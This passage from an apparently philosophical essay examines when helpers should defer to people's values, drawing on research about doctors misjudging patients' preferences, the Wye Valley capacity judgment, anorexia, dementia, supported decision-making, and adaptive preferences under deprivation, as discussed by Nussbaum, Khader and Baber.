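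### Doctors judging what patients care about

Doctors usually know far less about a patient than relatives do, though they know far more about treatments. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, a report for the King's Fund, a British health charity, argue that doctors often misjudge what patients want without ever finding out. They say a doctor needs to make a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. Their example is Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure. She has a breast removed because of cancer, on her surgeon's insistence. Later she learns that a friend of the same age refused surgery and took hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else first. Susan would have done the same had she known. The hospital would have held an inquiry if the laboratory had mixed up her samples, but nobody investigates a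 mistake about what she cared about.

Doctors believe that 71 per cent of breast cancer patients give top priority to keeping the breast, but only 7 per cent of patients do. Doctors also believe that 96 per cent of patients considering chemotherapy give top priority to living as long as possible, compared with 59 per cent of the patients themselves.

Mulley and colleagues take these figures from research by Clara Lee and others, which they date to 2010. The percentages match the sample sizes of a survey that Lee, Levin and Sepucha (2008) presented at a conference in *Decision Making About Breast Cancer Treatment*, which is probably the source. In that survey, 14 providers and 15 patients answered the questions about surgery, and 27 providers and 17 patients answered those about chemotherapy and similar treatment. Ten of 14 providers is 71 per cent, and one of 15 patients is 7 per cent. If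 that survey is the source, one more patient whose top priority was keeping her breast would have doubled the patients' figure.

The comparison also does not test whether providers can predict a particular patient's priorities. Lee and colleagues asked breast cancer survivors, and people who treat the disease, to rate how important various facts and values were to patients' decisions. Of the patients, 87 per cent rated preserving fertility as not important, compared with only 4 per cent of the providers. This gap may have arisen because the providers were thinking of the young women they treat, for whom fertility can matter a great deal, while most of the 17 patients were past childbearing. Some other gaps are harder to explain away. Among patients considering reconstruction, 77 per cent thought it very or extremely important to avoid a prosthesis, compared with only 28 per cent of providers.

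In practice, patients' treatment seems to match their goals better than the ratings suggest. *The Quality of Decisions About Breast Cancer Surgery* reports that 90.9 per cent of patients had the operation that fitted their goals. The women answered after their treatment, so some may have adjusted their goals to fit what had been done. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors are hopeless at judging what matters to patients. Doctors probably learn this by talking to patients before operating, so even a doctor with a poor idea of what patients in general want can find out what a particular patient wants.

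*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the care that patients said they wanted at the end of life matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time. A mismatch can occur because a doctor misjudges what a patient wants, because nobody asks, or because nobody writes down the answer.

### Doctors and disabled people

Doctors also disagree with many disabled people about how well disabled people's lives go. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, surveyed American doctors in seven specialties and received 714 replies, a weighted response rate of 61 per cent. When asked how the overall quality of life of people with significant disability compares with that of people without, 82.4 per cent answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse".

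For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outsiders think that such people live an undesirable life. Whether they rated their lives good or poor, the people interviewed tied their quality of life to a balance of body, mind and spirit and to their relationships with other people, both of which are much harder for an observer in a clinic to see than a wheelchair.

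These two figures, which are often presented together, do not contradict each other, because the doctors compared two groups and the disabled people rated their own lives. Suppose 80 per cent of people without disabilities would have called their quality of life good or excellent. Then the doctors who answered "a little worse" would have been right about the average, even though more than half of disabled people were living well. The survey of doctors also asked about disability in general, so nobody knows which disabilities they had in mind.

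Doctors make a mistake when they apply the average to an individual patient. Iezzoni and colleagues describe interviews in which disabled people reported this. Some doctors had failed to offer women Pap tests or discuss contraception, wrongly assuming that they were not sexually active. Some believed that no one with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, and so refused pain relief for procedures that turned out to be excruciating. Mill predicted that general presumptions would be misapplied to individuals in this way. Iezzoni and colleagues also criticise the idea of a disability paradox, because it treats people without disabilities as the authorities on what a good life is. If a disabled woman says that she is living well, and there is no particular reason to doubt her, her statement needs no special explanation. Hilary Yancey argues that there often is no such reason.

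Being disabled or having a disabled relative seems to make surprisingly little difference to doctors' answers. Among doctors in either situation, 84.0 per cent gave the pessimistic answer, compared with 81.7 per cent of the others. Most of the first group were presumably thinking of a parent or a child, and seeing a relative struggle with stairs may leave a stronger impression than hearing that she had a good week.

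People can misjudge their own future lives in the same way that outsiders do. The 2026 review of very old patients cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others as equal to death or worse. Yet many people who live with one or more of these conditions want to go on living.

### Where the mistakes come from

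Some helpers get a person's preferences wrong because they are thinking about what would be best for the person instead. The 2019 study of life stories cites a survey in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mostly white and educated American women, said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one liked the idea of a tool that predicts what the patient would want. The other five said they would not use it, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Many interviewees thought the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine the decision.

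A surrogate like this may know what her father would have chosen and still decide differently, so doctors who treat her decision as evidence of his wishes will be misled. A fairly simple remedy is to ask surrogates to decide as the patient would. An earlier review cited in the 2019 study found that relatives predict better when researchers specifically tell them to do this. Liam's friend could do the same for herself by writing down what he would choose before she thinks about what she would like him to choose.

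Helpers also imagine themselves in the person's place but keep their own preferences. Mulley and colleagues warn doctors about this in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter article based on their report. A doctor who asks "What would I do in this situation?" assumes that the patient minds the same risks and side effects as he does. They think it equally natural for him to assume that the right treatment is the one he specialises in, or the one his hospital provides most often. In 2010 the rate at which patients with stable angina received a procedure to open their arteries varied nearly tenfold across 152 health districts in England. Patients' wishes can hardly vary that much between districts. Some of the variation comes from scientific uncertainty about what the treatment achieves, but *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* also attributes some of it to doctors' uncertainty about what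 patients want. The treatment then depends on what the local hospital offers.

Mistakes of this sort affect some patients more than others. In the breast surgery survey, doctors discussed removing only the lump with 91.4 per cent of patients, and removing the whole breast with 74.8 per cent. They mentioned the advantages of the smaller operation to 86.1 per cent and those of the larger one to 50.4 per cent. Among women whose goals pointed to the smaller operation, 93.7 per cent had it, but only 82.8 per cent of those whose goals pointed to the larger operation had that one. The doctors' preference for the smaller operation did little harm to patients who shared it. Iezzoni and colleagues report the opposite mistake with disabled women. Some doctors assume that a disabled woman with early breast cancer would rather lose the breast, because they think she cares little about how her body looks.

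## When false belief, incapacity or illness defeats the presumption

Doctors sometimes misread their patients, which gives every helper a reason to hold back. But holding back can also be a mistake when a person is about to act on a plainly false belief or is too ill to understand what they are told about their situation.

### False beliefs about means

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man who starts across an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks that anyone who knows about the bridge may grab him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty. Liberty, as Mill understands it here, is doing what one wants, and the man does not want to end up in the river. The man's false belief defeats the presumption in favour of his choice. The rescuer still acts on his values, because her reason for stopping him is his own wish to reach the other side alive, not her opinion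 about how he should live.

If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks others should warn the man and let him go, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. A midwife on her way to a difficult birth might sensibly use a bridge that a tourist should avoid. Mill makes an exception for people who are delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

Feinberg's soft paternalism generalises the idea by allowing others to stop a person from harming himself when his conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Ignorance can make conduct non-voluntary in this sense. Because the man doesn't know the bridge will collapse under him, he intends only to cross the river.

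Correcting a false belief usually restores deference, because nothing else was wrong with the choice. Suppose Liam's sister learns that the hotel he has booked for his reception has gone bankrupt. He is teaching and can't answer his phone, and his deposit will leave his account within the hour. She uses the laptop he left at her house to cancel the payment, and tells him as soon as the lesson ends. If he says that the owner is an old friend who needs the money and that he wants to pay anyway, she should let him, because he now knows about the bankruptcy.

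Some people hear the correction and reject it. A man may read the engineer's report and decide that engineers always exaggerate. Most people are wrong about something in this way, and few would remain in charge of their own lives if others could take over whenever they resisted good evidence. In *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, Linda Barclay (2024) makes a related point about Feinberg's standard, noting that most people would find it offensive if others interfered with every choice that was less than fully autonomous. Law and medicine therefore use a much lower standard, decision-making capacity.

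### The test of capacity

In England and Wales the standard comes from the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whose main rules Jackson (2015) sets out in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, a Court of Protection judgment. A court must assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes, on the balance of probabilities, that he lacks it. He lacks it if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain makes him unable to decide a particular matter at the relevant time. He is unable to decide if he cannot understand, retain, or use and weigh the relevant information, or cannot communicate a decision. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed.

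Capacity is therefore specific to a decision. A woman who cannot follow an explanation of heart surgery may still be able to decide who visits her, and a man who is delirious on Monday may be able to decide about his operation on Thursday. The assessment matters greatly because only adults with capacity have the absolute right to refuse treatment, and they do not have to justify a refusal to anyone.

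The Act also provides that nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise. The test is meant to identify the people whose refusals a doctor must accept, so it would be circular if a surgeon could take a refusal as proof that the patient cannot weigh information. The patient would then have a right to decide only while he agreed with the surgeon. Good reasons wouldn't help him, since the surgeon could call them rationalisations. Even close relatives often mispredict what a patient would choose, so a decision that looks foolish to an observer may come from values the observer has misread.

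The word "merely" still allows a refusal to prompt further inquiry. If a woman who has always been eager to live suddenly refuses an antibiotic, her doctor has a good reason to check whether the infection has confused her. But the answer has to come from how she handles the information. Her refusal is only a reason to look for an undercutting defeater.

### Mr B's refusal of an amputation

Losing capacity does not make a person's values irrelevant, as the Wye Valley case illustrates. Mr B was 73 and had lived with a serious mental illness since his twenties. He had diabetes, and a foot ulcer had become infected down to the bone. A surgeon expected him to die within a week or two at most without an amputation. With one, he might live about three years, an estimate another doctor called a "very approximate guess". Mr B had refused the operation for about a year.

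Jackson found that Mr B lacked capacity to decide about his foot. Mr B thought it would heal with proper care if the hospital let him use it. He heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, who gave him instructions about his medication. When anyone raised treatment, he became agitated and ended the conversation. He was like the man on the bridge, except that no one could make him understand the warning.

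The court then had to decide what was in his best interests. The hospital trust argued that his wishes and religious beliefs deserved very little weight because they were so closely connected with the cause of his incapacity. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, gave them more weight but also favoured operating, on a very fine balance. The psychiatrist who had assessed Mr B leaned the same way, though he told the court that he did not know where the balance lay.

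Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked to him for over an hour. Mr B said that he wasn't afraid of dying and that he did not want to go into a nursing home, because his partner had died in one. He also said that he didn't want the operation even if he was going to die, so his refusal did not depend on his false belief that the foot would heal. If he had refused only because of that belief, his refusal would have been poor evidence of what he cared about.

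Jackson declined to authorise the operation. He accepted the strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's interests, and that Mr B might adapt to losing the foot, as other patients had. He weighed these points against the strength and consistency of Mr B's opposition, the sedation staff would need to overcome it, and the near certainty that Mr B would never live in his own home again. He saw "fierce independence", a care worker's phrase, as Mr B's core quality. He also saw a difference between "fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them". The ruling covered only surgery against Mr B's will, so Mr B remained free to change his mind.

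Jackson held that once a person lacks capacity, there is no theoretical limit to how much or how little weight his wishes may carry, and that it would be wrong in principle to discount them automatically. Both sides had agreed that someone with full capacity could reasonably refuse this amputation, and Jackson saw no reason why Mr B's disability should remove that option. Mr B's will was substantially decisive, like that of Groll's Carl.

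One of Jackson's arguments was that Mr B had held his beliefs for so long that they were part of who he was, and that imagining him without them was like imagining "an unmusical Mozart". But if a man believed for fifty years that his doctors were poisoners, that would not show that he valued avoiding medicine. The case for deferring to Mr B is stronger because much of what he cared about had nothing to do with the voices he heard. He wanted his own home and his independence, and surgery could give him neither.

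At the time, the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, was consulting on a proposal close to a presumption of deference. Courts would assume that the wishes of a person without capacity determined his best interests unless there was good reason to depart from them. Jackson thought this would only produce arguments about what counted as a good reason. He may be right that it would not have made Mr B's case easier, but the trust would have had to explain why Mr B's wishes should not prevail, whereas under the existing law his wishes had to overcome the presumption in favour of life. In *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, Series (2016) calls the judgment influential and discusses it as part of this continuing debate.

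### Anorexia and the idea of a pathological value

Unlike Mr B, many people with anorexia nervosa can take in what their doctors tell them. They starve themselves, sometimes to death, yet may explain the danger as clearly as a doctor would. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women who had been ill for almost nine years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 of them had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. A standard interview for assessing capacity gave nearly the same split, 43 to 25.

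Some of these patients seem to reason well, but from alarming values. Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006), in *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents to find out what might affect competence to refuse treatment. The study found difficulties in thinking, and also changes in values that the disorder had caused. Patients described other parts of life losing their importance and the illness becoming part of their identity. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* mentions people for whom being thin comes to matter more than life. A test of whether someone can understand and weigh information may not detect a problem in these people, because they can weigh it, but they do so by that ranking.

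In a larger study, *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had the illness or had recently had it. All of them thought it right to impose treatment when necessary to save life. Many had resisted treatment themselves and were grateful afterwards. Several said that someone who accepts a high risk of dying from anorexia is usually expressing the disorder and not her true or settled view. But when life was not in danger, most thought legal compulsion undesirable because recovery depends on the patient's cooperation. They cared more about whether their parents and the staff had listened to them than about how far others had restricted their choices. Those who resented their treatment remembered feeling dismissed, belittled or punished.

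Gratitude from people whose values have changed is weak evidence. The researchers also could not interview women who had died. Nearly all the participants were in treatment, and only two had ever been under a formal compulsory order, though about half described some loss of choice. But treatment may restore values a patient already had. A seventeen-year-old with anorexia presumably cared about her friends and her future before she fell ill, and she may not have stopped. If she is grateful because she has those things back, her gratitude is stronger evidence than that of someone whose values have changed.

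Clinicians disagree about whether a value can be a symptom. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed doctors who treat eating disorders. In Japan 23 per cent, in the UK 32 per cent and in the US 35 per cent thought that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Those who thought so put significantly more emphasis on pathological values. In another survey, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent of respondents agreed that a patient's refusal is due to the illness and does not fully reflect her true wishes.

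Critics of the idea think it lets clinicians decide which values are acceptable. Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, propose judging a patient's ability to value rather than the content of her values. On their account, she must have values, have access to them, and be able to reason with them about the decision and act on the result. A failure counts against her capacity only if it is substantial and comes from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. They quote a patient who said one part of her wanted help while the other was screaming at her to run. Another patient wanted to eat the melon her mother brought to the hospital, but when the moment came her hands shook and she couldn't.

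The proposal suits these two patients because something was keeping them from what they themselves wanted. It also protects people with strange but workable values. Harcarik and colleagues discuss a man who feels that his healthy leg is not part of him and wants a surgeon to remove it. He can compare a life without the leg to a life of constant distress and choose between them, so he may well have capacity.

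But the proposal does not clearly cover the patient who started the dispute. If she ranks thinness first without ambivalence, reasons consistently from that ranking and acts on it, all four abilities seem intact. Harcarik and colleagues recommend talking at length with each patient, which may reveal other values that the illness prevents her from accessing. If it reveals none, their account appears to allow her to starve.

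Jennifer Hawkins, who argued that Quoyle could not see how badly his life was going, has a test of capacity that would cover this patient. As Harcarik and colleagues describe it, someone lacks capacity when there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake about her own good and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. The assessor therefore has to judge what is good for her, which Harcarik and colleagues want to avoid. The test also becomes circular if the only evidence that anorexia leads people to misjudge their good is that people with anorexia refuse treatment. *How should the law determine capacity to refuse treatment for anorexia?* (2019) argues that a court's reasoning was circular in a similar way, because it implied that anyone with the diagnosis lacks capacity.

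Some clinicians doubt that these patients have really chosen thinness over survival. According to *First, do no harm*, patients can often list the risks of refusing treatment but fail to see that the risks apply to them. If so, many of them hold a false belief about means, much like the man on the bridge, and existing tests of capacity already cover such beliefs in principle. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum thinks existing tests can deal with many apparently difficult cases, and that anyone who wants to add a criterion should first show that different assessors would apply it consistently and would not label capable people incapable. Harcarik and colleagues concede that they do not yet have such data.

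A helper can avoid the circle by looking at the history of the value instead of judging whether thinness is worth caring about. If the value appeared with the illness, displaced things the patient had cared about for years, and weakens when she regains weight, the helper has good reason to doubt that it is her own. The evidence is less clear after twenty years of illness, when Jackson's remarks about long-standing beliefs might apply to her too. But Mr B was at peace with his beliefs, whereas many people with anorexia describe being in conflict with theirs. Cave and Tan's *Severe and Enduring Anorexia Nervosa in the Court of Protection* (2017) examines five cases in which judges had to consider such patients when it was doubtful whether treatment would work. A patient's lack of capacity doesn't by itself justify feeding her by force, which may do her more harm than good.

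### Dementia and earlier values

People who recover from anorexia can say which of their values they stand by, but people with dementia rarely can. Andrew Franklin-Hall, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2024), imagines Mr Amato, who has lived fairly contentedly in a care home for two years. His children discover that he walks around the common areas half undressed and has almost no privacy in his room. He doesn't seem to mind, but he used to regard propriety and privacy as essential to a dignified life. Franklin-Hall also imagines Ms Bell, who has advanced dementia and is happily giving the family heirlooms to neighbours. She used to care a great deal about keeping them in the family. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

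Rebecca Dresser holds that what is good for patients like these depends on the capacities they have now. She grants that dignity and privacy are arguably part of an ordinary person's well-being, but calls it nonsense to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. On this view, nothing in Mr Amato's care home is wrong for him, though his children may be upset.

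The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) distinguishes people's *experiential* interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain from their *critical* interests in what they believe makes a life good, such as achievement or close relationships. He thinks a person's critical interests depend partly on her own convictions. Her current convictions count as long as she has a view of her life as a whole. Once she has lost that view, Dworkin would go by the convictions she used to have.

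Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that earlier values can become relevant, but thinks Dworkin turns to them too soon. In her view, people can value something without a conception of their whole life, as long as they can say what is good about it and recognise that they could be mistaken. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still do this, so their present values should count as much as anyone else's. In later work she requires even less, only the capacity to care about something in a sustained and emotionally serious way. Jaworska might well want to know whether Ms Bell is pleased by her neighbours' delight or has forgotten what the heirlooms are.

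Dworkin and Jaworska both give a person's present outlook exclusive authority until it falls below some threshold, and they count earlier values only after that. Franklin-Hall rejects this all-or-nothing structure and considers each value separately. If someone no longer cares about something he used to value, but still understands what it was and why he valued it, he has revised his values, and others should accept the change. If he can no longer understand the old value, he has not revised it, so it stands as his last authentic judgement. Mr Amato's children could therefore respect his new friendships and his enjoyment of group activities while still insisting on his privacy.

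This seems to describe both cases better than a single threshold does, but it is harder for a helper to apply. Ms Bell's joke could mean that she has let go of the heirlooms or that she doesn't know what her daughter is talking about. Relatives are also poor at predicting what people would want if they had dementia. When it is unclear what a person thinks, a helper can consider what she would lose now. Closing Mr Amato's door and helping him dress probably takes nothing from him that he would miss. Stopping Ms Bell would deprive her of a pleasure for the sake of a value she may no longer understand, so her daughter might do better to put aside the few pieces that mattered most and let her give away the rest.

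Franklin-Hall asks only what is good for Mr Amato and Ms Bell, and deliberately leaves out the question of who has the right to decide.

### Supported decision-making and surrogates

Many disability advocates would abolish surrogate decision-making altogether. They argue that nearly everyone can make decisions with the right help, such as simpler explanations, more time, or someone who understands how they communicate. In 2014 the committee that oversees the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted Article 12, on equal recognition before the law, as requiring states to replace surrogate decision-making with supported decision-making.

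Barclay uses Groll's terms to distinguish a supporter from a surrogate. A supporter treats the person's will as structurally decisive, so once he has had enough help, his decision ends the discussion. A surrogate makes the decision herself, even if she gives his wishes more weight than anything else. Jackson acted as a surrogate in this sense.

Advocates have serious evidence on their side. Barclay accepts that guardians have often taken over decisions that people could have made with help, which denied them the chance to get better at deciding. Some guardians have used their power for their own benefit, and well-meaning ones have often been misled by their own values. She agrees that most people with cognitive disabilities could make most of their own decisions if they had suitable support from early in life, but she disagrees with advocates about the remaining cases.

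Barclay describes a woman she knew, whom she calls Rose. Rose was fifty and terrified of doctors when she developed painful swelling in her legs, which turned out to come from lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. People close to her explained the illness and its treatment many times, but she kept refusing it. She told Barclay that her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she left the house. Her carers concluded that she had received extensive support and that they had to respect her decision. She died of the lymphoma.

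Barclay thinks that this treatment of Rose expressed a troubling attitude to the value of her life. The carers took her will as final and so did not consider her well-being, although she probably did not understand that she would die. Barclay does not argue that anyone should have forced months of chemotherapy on her. A surrogate might also have let her refuse it, on the ground that the distress would have been unbearable, but would have had to weigh that distress against Rose's life and admit that the choice was tragic.

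What the carers' conduct expressed is debatable. They could sincerely say that they valued Rose's life and were honouring her agency, and Barclay has to reply that an action can carry a public meaning nobody intended. Mill's bridge example gives Barclay's conclusion a simpler basis. Rose's refusal rested on a false belief that no one could correct, so it was weak evidence of what she wanted for herself. Unlike Mr B, she had apparently never said that she would refuse treatment even if it meant dying. A surrogate attending to Rose's well-being might also have looked for something short of chemotherapy that she could tolerate, such as better relief for the pain she complained of.

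The proposal becomes more ambitious for people who cannot speak and may never have formed a view about medicine or religion. Barclay agrees that those who know such a person well can often tell what food, music or company he likes, and that these wishes should usually be final. But Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that a trustee could do some or even all of his reasoning, as an artificial leg does the work of a missing one, without replacing his idea of the good with her own. Barclay objects that an artificial leg has no mind of its own and that a runner chooses to put it on. She also thinks that claiming to know someone's mind this well denies that he has a complicated inner life that others can barely see. People would object for the same reason if a husband announced his wife's opinions wherever they went.

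Barclay gives the example of Steve, who has a profound intellectual disability and whose greatest joy is eating. He is losing the ability to swallow and often chokes dangerously. A feeding tube would probably save his life, but it would end the one pleasure that everyone is sure he has. A trustee who claimed that Steve had decided for or against the tube would be making it up. Barclay thinks a surrogate should admit that nobody knows what Steve would choose, and then work out what is best for him from his known likes and aversions. Steve's values remain the standard as far as anyone can discover them, and the surrogate can be held to account for the decision.

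Some recent laws fall between the two positions. Barclay quotes a 2019 statute from the Australian state of Victoria that requires surrogates to give all practicable and appropriate effect to a person's will and preferences, unless this would cause the person serious harm. The statute creates a presumption of deference and specifies what defeats it. Under it, a surrogate for Rose would have had to start from her fear of doctors, and could have set it aside only by showing that going along with it would cause her serious harm.

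## When values were shaped by deprivation or pressure

Unlike Rose, who could not grasp what was happening to her, some people understand their situation but still seem content with very little, because they have never had more or were taught not to expect it. A helper who is guided by that contentment may do nothing for the people who most need help.

### Foxes, widows and brick carriers

The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the term *adaptive preference* for a preference formed by adjusting to what one can get. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox's wants were the only measure of his good, keeping him from the grapes would not harm him, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them.

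In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum explains that Elster distrusts preferences adapted to deprivation because they form without the person's control or awareness. He doesn't object when someone deliberately tries to want less, or changes his mind because he has learned something. Changes that come from learning tend to last, whereas a man who prefers the city while he lives there and the country once he has moved will prefer the city again if he returns.

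The economist Amartya Sen extended the idea to people who never wanted what they couldn't have. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, in which 45.6 per cent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows there tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concludes that satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing. The survey supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about values. A widow who calls her health good may care about health as much as anyone but have a low idea of what good health is. Someone who wanted to help her would then have to correct that belief, but could leave her values alone.

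Nussbaum adds the examples of women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children. None of this struck her as wrong. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently felt no anger about their conditions. Afterwards they pressed local officials for water, electricity and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to return to their old way of life.

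### Why a bad origin is not enough

One might infer from these cases that a helper has no reason to defer to this woman's values, because deprivation shaped them. Their origin would then be an undercutting defeater, because her holding them would no longer be a sign that they are good for her.

As it stands, the argument for discounting values because circumstances shaped them applies to everybody. Parents, schools and laws shape what all of us care about, and comfort shapes people as much as hardship does. Nussbaum remarks that privileged people get used to being pampered and may feel unusually discontented when the pampering stops. If a poor woman's low expectations don't count because her circumstances shaped them, neither do a rich man's high expectations or those of the helper judging them both.

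Adapting one's preferences to what is possible is often good. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people drop such ambitions when they find out what they can do. Their preferences change much like those of the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, and they are usually better off. Nussbaum thinks Elster needs a theory of what everyone is entitled to in order to distinguish these people from those whom feudalism taught not to hope for equality.

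A more careful version of the inference depends on how the values were formed. In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill wrote that men want in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that they had turned the whole force of education towards producing her. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, said that Indians under British rule had come to think like good country-house servants, whose highest ambition was promotion to the upper rooms. A slave's contentment gives a helper almost no evidence that slavery suits her, because her masters would have trained her to be content however badly it suited her. By contrast, if two children grow up in a musical family and one sells his violin at eighteen, his sister's love of music is some evidence that music suits her, because the same upbringing could have left her without that love.

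Even this version isn't enough to decide a case. Some religious communities raise their children so thoroughly in the faith that hardly any leave, but it would be rash to conclude that the adults don't care about it. A history like theirs is a reason for a helper to look further.

### Testing a suspect value

A helper could tell the person how the value arose and see whether he still endorses it. Elster and Gerald Dworkin both think it important that people examine where their desires came from, and sometimes this works. For Nehru, the search for independence began with seeing how Indians had learned to accept a subordinate place. But a slave whose masters taught her to prize obedience may be grateful for the lesson. Hawkins's trusting schoolgirl would likewise pass Sumner's tests for authentic values. Learning the origin can also embarrass people about sound values. Liam might be mortified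 to discover that he took up the piano to impress a boy at school, but he would care just as much about teaching music.

A helper could also offer something better and see whether the value survives. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) argues that her preferences were never deformed. She wanted a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with them to no home at all, and she reasonably expected to end up on the street if she left. When her own family took her back, she got what she had wanted all along. Baber thinks the women in Andhra Pradesh had never liked dirty water either, and had just learned that they could get something else. On her view, real adaptive preferences are rare.

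Nussbaum and Baber are closer on Vasanti than this suggests. Nussbaum says that Vasanti always thought the beatings were bad but lacked the idea that she had a right not to suffer them. Neither philosopher has much evidence about Jayamma. Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what she believed her rights were, but Baber's confidence that Jayamma would readily take a better job also rests on Nussbaum's account.

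People's responses to better options can mislead in two ways. First, refusing a way out does not prove that a value is sound. Baber's example of preferences that really did change is the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, whose hostages became attached to the robbers, rejected help from officials and defended their captors after they were freed. One begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. Second, people may turn down an improvement they want because they doubt it will arrive. Baber suspects this of Americans who ask for coal-mining jobs when politicians promise them green ones.

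The philosopher Serene Khader adds a standard for the value itself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book, quotes her definition. An adaptive preference, in her sense, is one that

- is inconsistent with basic flourishing,
- formed under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and
- might change, we believe, if the person examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

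Khader's definition excludes the disappointed opera singer, because people can flourish without singing at La Scala. It also excludes a monk from a comfortable family who chooses to fast and pray, because he did not form his values in deprivation. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions *cause* such preferences, and she denies that people who have them must lack autonomy. The reviewer thinks she reaches that denial too quickly. She argues that urging people to abandon their cultures would be wrong or useless, but a claim can be true even if it would be wrong to say it to someone.

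Flourishing is an outside standard, the kind that defenders of deference worry about. Khader keeps it vague and minimal, and wants outsiders to work out the details with the people concerned. She admits that someone who really does not want to flourish is a difficult case for her view. Khader's third condition also relies on a prediction by the outsider, and an overconfident outsider will make that prediction about everyone. The standard seems most useful for deciding which values to look into, such as one that leaves a woman malnourished. What she chooses once she has a real alternative is better evidence of what she cares about, because it comes from her.

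### Sensible bargains

Khader argues that outsiders often mistake a forced compromise for a damaged value. They take a choice among bad options for a wholehearted preference, or they miss that a person had to give up one part of a good life to keep another. Her example is a wife who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband. The wife cares about her health, but if she refuses, she could lose his income and her physical safety. The reviewer says she would rather die later of HIV than sooner of starvation or assault. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that clear cases of forced trade-offs like these should not count as adaptive preferences at all. The mother it describes, who marries a financially stable man because she cannot otherwise feed her daughter, does not need her values corrected.

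The wife already knows the value of her health and would learn nothing from a campaign about it. She lacks a way to refuse without losing her home. So a helper who doubts somebody's values should give them more options before discounting those values. If the wife drops the bargain once she has somewhere else to go, she never held the value that outsiders attributed to her. If she keeps it, the helper has learned that she prefers it even when she could leave, and has imposed nothing, since she could turn down the offer.

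The new option has to be believable. Baber points out that people reasonably judge their prospects by looking at others in the same position. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor from Ahmedabad who makes videos, as saying that when poor women see a film of other poor women working as health workers, they conclude that they could learn about health too. The same information might not persuade them if it came from an official from the capital.

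Money alone may not be enough. Khader notes that some women face more violence at home once they earn more. Baber cites research which found that, in many of the countries studied, women in paid work were at least as likely as other women to say that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Acceptance was lower among women with more schooling and women in wealthier households. It also fell quickly in some places. In Nigeria, it fell from 44 to 21 per cent of women between 2003 and 2013. Baber suggests that many women had been reporting the local rules, not endorsing them, and began to see the difference as they learned how people live elsewhere. That could explain the fall, but so could a change in the rules or in what women thought of them.

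Changing someone's mind without changing her circumstances can leave her worse off. Baber thinks Jayamma would rank a better job highest, but would rather do her present job without resentment than with it. A helper who persuades her that her employer at the kiln is wronging her, and has nothing else to offer, gives her only the resentment. This worry is less serious when people can act together. The women in Andhra Pradesh became much more discontented and used their discontent to put pressure on the government.

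### Pressure from a partner or a closed group

Elster distinguishes adaptation from cases in which someone deliberately manipulates another person's desires. The distinction matters to a helper because a manipulator, unlike a drought, can work against the help. For example, a controlling husband who learns that his wife's sister has offered her a room may take away her phone.

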